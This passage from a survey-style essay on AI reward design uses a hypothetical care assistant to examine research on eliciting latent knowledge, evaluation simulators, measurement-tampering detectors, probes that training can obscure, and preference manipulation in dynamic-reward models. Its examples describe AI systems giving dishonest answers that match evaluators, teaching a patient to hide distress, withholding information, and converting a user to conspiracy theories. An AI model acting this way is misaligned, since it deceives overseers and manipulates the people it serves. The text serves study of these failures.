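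Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, doesn't help the assistant choose between these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The first three accounts in the table need little more than a description of Ann's behaviour, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The fourth also has to specify her wishes and her particular biases, which they argue makes it more complex. Reversing both what Ann wants and how she pursues it produces an opposite account that is nearly as simple as the fourth and predicts the same behaviour, so simplicity gives the assistant almost no reason to believe that she wants relief rather than more distress.

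The results about simplicity are less rigorous than the first theorem, but the main difficulty doesn't depend on them. They hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a term with no agreed definition, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that we nevertheless often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, and conclude that we must share normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. For example, most of us assume that someone in Ann's position dislikes being in distress. Designers can build in the same assumptions, and for ordinary cases that may be enough. But they can't check whether the assumptions are right from her behaviour alone. There is also a gap between what she wants and how well she is doing.

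### The incentive to find out more

Even when the assumptions of Claim 4 hold, the agent still has a motive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example. An assistant that is unsure what Ann wants may question her until she is exhausted, because better information would improve everything it does for her afterwards. It would hold back only to the extent that its estimate of her welfare accounted for her exhaustion.

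Robots can also learn people's goals by arranging situations that reveal them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that steers people towards "Critical Decision Points", where people with different goals would do different things next. Someone mixing batter might be making pancakes or muffins, and the robot learns little from watching her mix. When she has to reach for a frying pan or a muffin tin, her choice reveals the goal. The robot scores each situation by adding up, over all pairs of possible goals, how much the predicted next actions differ. It then plans several steps ahead, balancing what it would learn against progress with the task.

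Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, in simulation and with real robots. Their robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. In the cooking task, a robot that only maximised information made many moves that didn't serve the person's goal.

Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person's goal is. The method works because the designers also give the robot a complete list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of ways someone with that goal might act. They assume, too, that the person keeps the same goal throughout. These assumptions are reasonable in a kitchen, where steering somebody towards the cupboard does little harm. Ann's assistant, however, might learn most from leaving her without painkillers for a night, because only someone in real pain would get up to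 ask for them.

An assistant may even learn more about a person by keeping information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants that fully share the person's goals in a world that neither fully observes. By their definition, an action interferes with her observations if another action would leave her better informed and have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward. They prove that when the person picks whichever option has the highest immediate reward, the assistant's best response can require interference to learn what she prefers.

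For example, suppose Ann would choose soup over fish, whatever her tastes, if she knew the fish was overcooked. If the assistant doesn't tell her, her choice shows which dish she prefers, though she may have a poor lunch. This reason for interference disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays her part in the game optimally. Emmons and colleagues find two other reasons. The assistant may interfere to signal something that only it knows, or it may withhold information because a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when she has more to consider. They avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though she will be less certain. But Ann is unlikely to know her assistant's policy in that much detail.

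### Asking the agent

After watching Ann for months, the assistant may know more about her condition than its designers do. They could then ask it how she is doing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its questioners can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in a 2021 report, which contrasts two systems that the same training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what it believes, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence. The two systems give the same answers as long as the judge is right.

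Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem precisely. The agent receives a question about a variable Y and answers with a value. The answer is *truthful* if it is the actual value of Y, and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. One of their examples is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they mislead him, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so he ignores their correct reports. His calls are also honest, but he makes mistakes he could have avoided with the evidence he had.

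The distinction matters because designers can't see an agent's beliefs directly, so they can't easily reward honesty. They can reward true answers to questions they can check. An agent that maximises this reward will give the answer it considers most probable, which is the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful (Theorem 4.1). This requires that the agent's observations fully determine the value of Y. Ann's face and words don't fully determine it, so her assistant might honestly report its best guess and still be wrong.

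Rewarding true answers works only if somebody can recognise them. *Proper scoring rules* give forecasters the highest average score for reporting their actual probabilities, but applying these rules requires knowing the true outcome. A weather forecaster can check the next day whether it rained, but there is no similar way to check how Ann really felt last Tuesday.

### The evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues therefore add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms its best guess about Y and rewards the agent for giving the same answer. They use the term *evaluation simulator* for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider right. This generalizes Christiano, Cotra and Xu's human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

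Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make *learnable* mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator and gives dishonest answers. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose the assistant has taught Ann to hide her distress and is 90 per cent sure that she is in distress. It is also 95 per cent sure that an evaluator who sees only her face will judge her content. Answering "content" would then earn the reward with probability 0.95, and answering "in distress" with probability 0.05. Random mistakes don't favour the dishonest answer in this way. If the evaluator knew Ann's condition but recorded the wrong answer one time in ten, "in distress" would earn the reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 for "content".

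The designers might respond by training only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the most probable answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Their behaviour differs only where the evaluator makes mistakes, which never happens in training, so no feedback on behaviour there can separate them.

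Imagine that the designers train the assistant on patients whose condition they have established beyond doubt, through months of diaries and interviews. The assistant answers every question correctly. Then they ask it how Ann is doing, after it has taught her to hide her distress, and use its answer from 0 to 10 as its reward, minus the usual deductions:

| Action | Reward if its answers are honest | Reward if it simulates an evaluator who sees her face |
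|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause of her distress | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Teach her to hide distress | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

The honest assistant and the evaluation simulator both have perfect training records. Asking the honest assistant about Ann's hidden state makes treating her earn more reward than hiding the problem, but if the designers ask the evaluation simulator, they are again rewarding the look on Ann's face.

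The second theorem proves only that a bad outcome is possible, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. It doesn't give a probability for that outcome, and real training methods are more likely to produce some kinds of network than others, even when they perform equally well. That might make honesty more likely if reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an evaluator, but it might also make honesty less likely. The theorem does prove that a perfect record on checkable questions can't, by itself, guarantee honesty on the others.

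The results also depend on Friedl and colleagues' assumption that the agent and the designers describe the world with the same variables, so that both know what a question refers to. An assistant might have no internal variable for "how Ann is doing", and it would then be unclear what an honest answer is. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the agent's answer affect only its reward. That isn't true if a nurse comes whenever the assistant reports distress. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't depend on that condition.

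Some researchers try to influence how a model generalizes to cases that nobody can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training the model under oversight of varying strength, telling it how strong the oversight is each time, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model may extend the pattern as intended. But because it has had no feedback from an ideal evaluator, it may instead answer as if for one only slightly better than those used in training.

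*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to have a second, honest persona that reports on what the model did. The persona detected misbehaviour with 96 per cent accuracy on a benchmark built around a model that Anthropic had trained to conceal its habits. Outside observers couldn't have recognised the behaviour as a fault, which suggests that the persona draws on the model's own knowledge. The paper acknowledges that some of the accuracy comes from shortcuts.

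### Detecting tampered measurements

Designers may not need to answer every question fully if they can recognise when the evidence no longer matches the truth. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study cases in which an AI system subverts several measurements at once, so that the result looks good when it isn't. Because the system has to predict the measurements, it may represent the tampering internally, and a detector might use that representation.

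They built four sets of text examples to test such detectors. In one set, inspired by the ELK report, a short computer program places a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then take turns running code, and three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, hard enough and labelled as a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has made the vault report the right shine and label. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

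The detector learns from two kinds of data. In the *trusted* examples, the actions are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. The *untrusted* examples are harder, and some contain tampering, but these are not labelled. For the vault, there were 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. In 40 per cent of the untrusted examples, every measurement was positive and the diamond was present. In another 10 per cent, every measurement was positive but the diamond was missing. Roger and colleagues tested how often the detector gave a random example of the first kind a higher score than a random example of the second. Guessing would succeed half the time.

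Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the datasets but worse than a model trained on the true answers. In the trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" always coincide, so the detector may learn either, a difficulty that Friedl and colleagues later formalised. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the examples by hand, and no model was trying to avoid detection.

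Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a more general approach, which looks for internal activity that differs substantially from the model's activity in a trusted setting. They tested many detectors on models with planted faults. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the approach may be useful when the stakes are low but needs considerable progress before anyone relies on it when the stakes are higher.

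In Ann's case, the measurements might be her face, her voice, her sleep and what she tells a friend. The trusted examples could come from patients whose human carers were not pressing them to seem cheerful. A detector might then flag Ann's cheerfulness as having an unusual cause. Roger and colleagues could score their detectors because they knew where every diamond was, but the AI's designers would not know how every patient really felt. They therefore could not easily tell how many cases of hidden distress their detector had missed.

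### Rewards read from inside the model

Designers can base the reward on a model's internal activity, as well as using that activity to raise an alarm, with a probe like those Allchin used, fitted to recognise a particular concept. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to judge answers to science questions. A probe reads the internal activity of a language model whose weights stay fixed and estimates whether an answer meets each of several criteria. These estimates supply the reward for training another model. Fitting the probe took only 500 judged answers, although according to the paper a large change of subject may require new ones.

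In Ann's case, the designers could build a belief-based reward by fitting a probe to the assistant's network to detect whether it represents her as suffering. This reward would not rely on what the assistant says. Theorem 5.2 would not strictly apply, because it concerns training methods that can't tell well-performing agents apart, and an honest agent and an evaluation simulator may differ internally even if they behave identically.

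Training may obscure what the probe reads, a danger that Ward and colleagues pointed out for tools that look inside a system. If the reward falls whenever the probe detects suffering, training can raise the reward either by making the assistant relieve Ann's suffering or by changing how the network represents suffering, so that the probe no longer recognises it.

How easily this happens depends partly on how the designers use the probe's score. If the training algorithm can adjust the network directly to lower the score, it can do so without changing what the assistant does. If the algorithm only receives the score as a number for each attempt, it can't make that direct adjustment and can only make attempts with good scores more common. Training may still favour attempts whose internal activity happens to mislead the probe.

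Recent results are more encouraging than many researchers had feared. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image and language models against probes for unwanted concepts such as sycophancy and harmful content. The original probe often became unreliable when training could adjust the network through the probe's score, but otherwise largely kept working. In most settings, a new probe fitted after training could still detect the concept. In some cases, the concept survived only in a form that simple probes miss. These findings concern the runs they evaluated, and they expect that other mechanisms may appear in larger models.

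To refit a probe for suffering, the designers would need new labelled examples from patients whose true condition they knew, including some who had been hiding their distress. Patients who later admit hiding it could supply a few such examples, but they may differ from those who never admit it.

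## When the hidden state can itself be changed

Suppose the designers could always infer exactly how content Ann was. An assistant rewarded for her contentment would still earn 8 for talking her into expecting little and 5 for treating the cause of her distress, since neither score depends on an error in that inference.

A reward on a hidden variable is safe from tampering when the agent can't influence the variable, or can do so only by performing its task. Hibbard's agent earned reward for guessing the position of a switch it couldn't move, so it had to keep observing it. The agent in the diamond grid could change the number of diamonds in the goal area, but only by moving real ones. Welfare meets neither condition, because an assistant must be able to influence how Ann is doing to be useful to her, and it could do so in many ways its designers didn't intend.

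### How Ann is doing and how she judges it

Ann's contentment, C, depends on her circumstances, K, and on the standards by which she now judges them, N, so C = f(K, N). Both C and N are hidden. The assistant can raise C by improving her circumstances or by changing her standards. If N₀ stands for the standards she held before the assistant acted, the value of her situation by those standards is V = f(K, N₀), which changing N does not directly affect.

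The definition of an instrumental control incentive gives a way to calculate how much of the reward comes through her standards. When the assistant talks her into expecting little, her contentment C is 9 and the reward is 8. If the same conversations had had the same effect on her circumstances but left her standards unchanged, her contentment would have been f(K, N₀) = 2 and the reward 1. The change in her standards therefore accounts for 7 of the 8 points, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her standards.

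*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that people's preferences shift with age, hunger, scarcity and past choices. After choosing between two options, for example, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preference was weak. In a randomised trial before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. This evidence makes it hard to treat people's standards as fixed, though it doesn't show that a machine could talk someone into accepting misery.

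Some evidence also casts doubt on the idea of reading a person's original standards. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference can help form it. If so, N₀ may not exist in much detail until somebody asks Ann what she wants, and her answer may depend on how they ask.

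### Three theories of welfare as reward targets

Whether lower expectations make Ann better off depends on what welfare is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

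Under each theory, the designers would reward a different variable. The table extends Ann's case with two more invented actions, a drug that lifts her mood and a campaign to frighten her into accepting treatment. It shows the assistant's reward after subtracting 3 for treating her with her agreement or 1 for any other action. For simplicity, health is the only item on the objective list.

| Action | Reward for pleasure | Reward for satisfying her present desires | Reward for health |
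|---|---|---|---|
| Treat her with her agreement | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Give her a drug that lifts her mood | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Talk her into expecting little | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Frighten her into treatment | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Every column has a different winner, and none of them is treatment with her agreement.

If welfare is pleasure, the assistant can raise Ann's welfare by changing how she feels, without improving anything else in her life. Bostrom's electrodes are the extreme case. A committed hedonist might answer that the drug is not a shortcut, because if it has no bad effects later, it has made Ann better off using few resources. Anyone who objects to the drug for reasons other than its later effects has to believe that something besides feelings matters.

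If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, the target is for the world to match what Ann wants. The drug earns little reward because she still wants somebody to deal with the cause of her distress. But the assistant can also produce a match by changing what she wants. It could remove desires that are hard to satisfy, or add easy ones. Parfit imagines someone who makes you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, then supplies it free for life. Every morning you wake with a strong desire for an injection and satisfy it. A theory that adds up all satisfied desires implies that your life has improved, which few people would accept. The theory can avoid this by counting only some desires, such as those Ann had before she met the assistant or those that concern her life as a whole, but the designers then have to decide which ones.

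An objective list removes the reward for changing feelings or desires as such. The assistant may still have a reason to change them, because Ann has to agree to the treatment and frightening her may be the easiest way to get her agreement. The designers could add her control over her own decisions to the list. In this example, treatment with her honest agreement would then earn the most again if losing that control reduced the reward by more than 2 points. But somebody would have to decide which conversations take away her control, which is harder than deciding whether she is healthy. An objective list also lets the assistant earn reward by overriding a refusal she has thought about carefully.

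### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Philosophers call a desire that has changed to fit what is available an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should count as a measure of how well a society serves them if those wants have shrunk to fit what it offers. He distinguished this from deliberately trying to change one's own desires, since the fox neither chooses to stop wanting grapes nor notices the change.

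This distinction is a problem for any reward that depends only on a person's present state. Two patients may have the same illness, the same modest hopes and the same contentment, but one has thought her way to acceptance and the other has given up because nobody listened. A reward computed from C, K and N treats them the same, even if we measure all three perfectly. To tell them apart, the reward would have to depend on how each patient came to want what she wants.

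The economist Amartya Sen (1987) raised a related objection in *On Ethics and Economics*. People who have been poor or dominated for a long time often learn to want only what seems attainable and to take pleasure in small comforts. Measuring their welfare by pleasure or satisfied desire then understates their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, treats such adaptive preferences as a reason to assess people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health and planning their own lives. By that test, learning to expect little does not improve Ann's situation.

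In most of the cases that Sen and Nussbaum discuss, nobody set out to make the deprived person content. An assistant rewarded for people's contentment would have an incentive to do so, and it could adapt its approach to each person.

Adaptation isn't always bad. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. Suppose Ann's illness had no treatment. By her original standards, doing nothing would be the best remaining option, earning 3, while helping her to expect less would earn only 1. An assistant rewarded on those standards would leave her in distress, although many people in her position are glad of help in coming to terms with an illness.

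### Direct learning when wants can change

Everitt and colleagues showed that a direct learning agent has no reason to falsify the user's data, but in their model the agent can't change what the user wants (W).

If it can, the diagram needs a separate node for what she wants at each time, with an arrow from the agent's first action to W₂. This creates the path

A₁ → W₂ → R₂,

which passes through none of the agent's later actions. The rule about later actions no longer applies, so the agent may have a reason to change what she wants.

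The grid with one rock and one diamond within reach shows the difference. If the user's tastes are fixed, the agent does best by asking the expert, which has an expected value of 1. Telling her stories about the luxurious afterlife of people who ask for rocks would not help, because her answers afterwards would reveal less about what she really wants. But if such stories could make her truly want both objects, the agent could tell them, collect both objects and expect a value of 2. It could do this without misreading her or persuading her to say anything false, and learning her wants more accurately would help it check that the persuasion had worked.

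Whether an agent has this incentive depends on how easily the user changes her mind and on which version of her wants the reward refers to. If the second reward depended on W₁ instead of W₂, this path would disappear, but the agent would keep serving wants that she might have abandoned for good reasons.

### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of this problem. They call it a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

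- S, a set of states of the outside world;
- Θ, a set of *cognitive states* the person can be in;
- A, a set of actions the AI system can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′, given their present states and the action;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each cognitive state θ.

A person's cognitive state includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is a little broader than her standards. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would infer if designers applied it to her in that state. They prefer this to her "true" reward function because they doubt that anyone could recover one, or that one exists. Existing methods don't separate a person's lasting preferences from her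 moods and mistakes, so they may infer, for example, that people who click on misleading headlines want more of them.

A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate what happens to her in another. For example, someone who is sober can object to what a friend would let her do when drunk. The model can represent this because every reward function scores every event, including those that occur when the person is in a different cognitive state.

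Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the world's state, and using a single reward function that takes it into account, leaves the main question open. If an action changes the person from θ to θ′, the designers still have to decide whether θ, θ′ or some third state should evaluate it. They can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process only after making that choice, if necessary by including the whole history in the state.

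A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. If such a policy exists, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, calling any policy optimal means giving some of the person's possible selves priority over others. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designers know all the reward functions and how they change, so better measurement wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

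### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. At each step, he evaluates the action as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
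| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob in his natural state wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he lost interest. No policy is best by both standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, and the system evaluates each action by the standards he holds when it acts. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective. Over H steps, leaving him alone throughout gives a total reward of 10H. Showing him the material at every step gives −100 at first, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. This exceeds 10H when H is greater than 20/9, so converting him gives more reward than leaving him alone if there are at least three steps.

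The system could instead evaluate the whole sequence by Bob's standards at the end, which is the *final reward* objective, or by his standards at the start, which is the *initial reward* objective. Over ten steps, the three objectives give these totals:

| Whose standards count | Always leave him alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
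| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

Ann's case involves the same choice. Her contentment measures outcomes by her present standards, so it favours talking her into expecting little. Her original standards favour treatment, which scores 5, compared with 1 for lowering her expectations.

### Is it a mistake to convert Bob?

A defender of the real-time objective can say that the example begs the question. If the numbers are right, the converted Bob gains far more than the natural Bob loses, so the system ought to convert him. On this view, the conclusion sounds wrong only because people don't believe the numbers.

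Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence needs two disputed assumptions. The first is that how well a life goes is the sum of how well each moment goes. The second is that 100 points for a conspiracy theorist mean the same as 100 points for the man he used to be. They provisionally accept the first, since all the objectives they consider are sums, but remain neutral about the second.

The defender might add that if Bob objected to conversion, his initial score should reflect all its consequences. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 to make conversion a bad choice. But if the natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, the converted Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop adjusting. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

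Their reply shows that the real-time objective needs a justification, not that it is wrong. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure, and that pleasures at different times are comparable, has such a justification and will accept the conversion if the scores measure pleasure. Designers who choose this objective because it is the usual way to add up rewards have taken the same position without arguing for it. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to using this objective, because they count each click when it happens.

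### Judging by the end or by the beginning

Judging by final standards gives the system even more reason to convert Bob, though it has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. His early objections count against the plan under real-time reward, but under final reward they have no effect once he has changed his mind. Conversion then gets the higher reward even if there is only one step, because he scores it at 100 afterwards, while being left alone would have scored 10.

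Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles this objective, because people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them and an answer can change the standards they use. The resemblance is inexact and depends on simplifying assumptions about how training works. Even so, it shows a limit of the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers. With that feedback, the assistant could still gain by persuading a customer to care less about picture quality.

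The initial reward objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the system for keeping him one. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the outset. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

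Asking people again from time to time doesn't reliably solve the problem, because if the system has kept a user in the same state of mind, they may repeat the same preference. Updates can even add a reason for lock-in, because if the designers revise the assistant's reward function whenever Ann changes her mind, an assistant that takes this into account when planning has a reason to stop her from changing it.

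An AI system can influence people's preferences without talking to them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. The person can put onions in pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and she comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so she can earn three points of enjoyment per soup if she enjoys only onions, but one if she enjoys only deliveries. A robot with a real-time objective may therefore block the plates until she switches to onions. A robot that judges by her initial taste for deliveries may instead block the onions so that she doesn't learn to like them.

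### Why longer horizons can favour influence

Converting Bob increases the system's reward only if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, using two definitions. A policy influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had taken no action. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences her.

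This definition is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. A system rewarded only for behaving randomly gets no extra reward for changing its user. But if its random behavior changes the user anyway, the reward still creates an incentive for influence under this definition.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite world with two cognitive states in which nothing happens by chance. The person starts in one state, the system can move her to the other by taking a particular action, and she can never return. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem says that real-time reward creates an incentive for influence over any sufficiently long horizon if

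r̄(best policy after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε,

for some positive margin ε. The reason is that changing the person has a limited cost, while the advantage of having changed her accumulates at every step. If the cost is L and the average advantage is δ, influence starts to pay after roughly L/δ steps.

This weakens one obvious safeguard for Ann, a larger deduction for talking her into expecting little. Suppose the designers raise that deduction from 1 to 20, either treatment or persuasion lasts for good, and the assistant earns her contentment every month. After T months, treatment has earned 8T − 3 and persuasion 9T − 20. Treatment is ahead for the first 16 months, they are level after 17, and persuasion is ahead from then on. If persuasion leaves Ann even slightly more content than treatment would, a single deduction only postpones the problem. Deducting more than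 1 point for every month her standards remain lowered would prevent it, but the designers would need to recognise that the assistant had lowered them.

Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, but the calculation for him gives the same result. This result doesn't mean that designers should always choose short horizons. A misleading headline can attract clicks immediately, while the harm appears only later, when readers stop trusting the site. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait.

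Some kinds of influence yield more reward than leaving the person alone only over intermediate horizons. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and the reward falls by 1 each step after that. Over five steps, influence totals 4, less than the 5 for leaving her alone. Over six steps, it totals 10, compared with 6. It still leads at fifteen steps, by 19 to 15, but falls behind at sixteen. Designers who lengthen the horizon to remove the incentive for one kind of influence may therefore create an incentive for another.

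### The reluctant poet

If Ann's original standards are the right ones, the designers might fix them as the target. Carroll and colleagues show that this can still reward the assistant for changing the person, even though it can't change the original standards.

They adapt an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to do so. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and score it at −10 per step. The best policy by his initial standards is still to get him writing and keep him at it, because the initial reward objective doesn't count his later score, however long his unhappiness lasts.

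The final reward objective produces an odder plan. The assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns when he is away from poetry, so he ends up approving of all the years of writing that he hated at the time.

In Derek's case, the change in his standards is a by-product of the life he wanted. Changing someone's standards can also be a means of getting them what they want. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, he raises his aim to three and drinks two. By his original standards, his situation now scores 0, up from −1, because he has fully met his goal. By his new standards it scores −5, because he is worried and still falling short. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but the mechanism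 is common enough, since people's standards affect what they do.

The same mechanism applies to Ann. The diagram of her case gives the assistant no path through her present standards to the value of her situation by her original ones. That holds only if her standards don't affect her circumstances. In reality, they influence whether she takes her medicine, sees her friends or asks for help. Adding an arrow from N to K creates the path

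action → N → K → V.

An assistant rewarded according to her original standards would still gain nothing by making her content with less. But it might gain by making her more anxious, ambitious or obedient, if that led her to do things that rate highly by those standards.

Part of the difficulty is that a reward function in a DR-MDP scores states of the world and actions, but doesn't directly score changes in the person's mind. Charlie might well have said at the start that he didn't want to be frightened into drinking more, and a fuller account of his original standards would penalize the plan for frightening him. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people evaluate changes from one reward function to another. That would help less with Derek, who wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy. People knowingly choose hard lives, and it isn't obvious that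 an assistant does wrong by helping them. But most people would expect the assistant to reconsider once Derek had spent several years regretting his choice.

### Constraints on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP by treating a person's preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to general values. They also separate preferences from beliefs about the world. Telling Ann falsely that no treatment exists changes her beliefs, while persuading her that her comfort is unimportant changes what she values. Both lower her expectations, but correct information would undo only the change in her beliefs.

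In their proposal, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over her whole course of life with it, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If D(θ_t, s_t) measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions at time t, where s_t covers both her situation and her beliefs, a policy is acceptable only if

Σ γᵗ D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε.

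Here γ determines how much later conflict counts, and ε is the total conflict the designers will tolerate. Suppose the assistant persuades Ann to stop asking for relief while she still thinks of herself as someone who fights for her health. The conflict between her behavior and her view of herself would count against the assistant. But if the assistant also persuaded her to give up that view, it would remove the conflict and meet the limit.

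Another limit is on how much the person would regret the course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. This should discourage an assistant from indulging wishes that Ann will later regret. But it has the same weakness as the final reward objective, because Bob has no regrets once he is a conspiracy theorist. To rule out his conversion, the designers have to restrict how far the system may change his preferences or beliefs, which Kanwal and Tran also propose.

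They offer their model as a sketch, without experiments, and much depends on the tolerances. A loose limit on changes to Ann's preferences still lets the assistant lower her expectations gradually, while a very tight one stops it from helping her accept an incurable illness.

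## Telling manipulation from help

A limit on how an assistant may change a person is useful only if its designers can tell the changes they object to from the rest. A causal influence diagram doesn't show the difference. For example, a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises might be rewarded when her results improve. It earns the reward by changing what she believes about mathematics, so its diagram has a path from the action through her beliefs to the reward. The diagram of a system that misleads her has the same path. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that the tutoring program would be useless if it ignored the incentive to change her beliefs, and that a student can ask for this kind of influence. They therefore object to some researchers' proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation.

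### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features, in different combinations.

A system has an *incentive* to behave in a certain way if that behavior raises its reward in training. An instrumental control incentive is one exact version of this. Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation systems learn in practice to come from such incentives, so designers have reason to remove them even if they aren't part of the definition of manipulation.

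A system has *intent* if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a deliberate pattern from an accident, such as a harmful message that a system tries once while exploring. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

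*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, it is persuasion when she agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. But they leave open what she has to be unaware of. Few people understand how a recommendation system works, so on a strict reading almost everything it does is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

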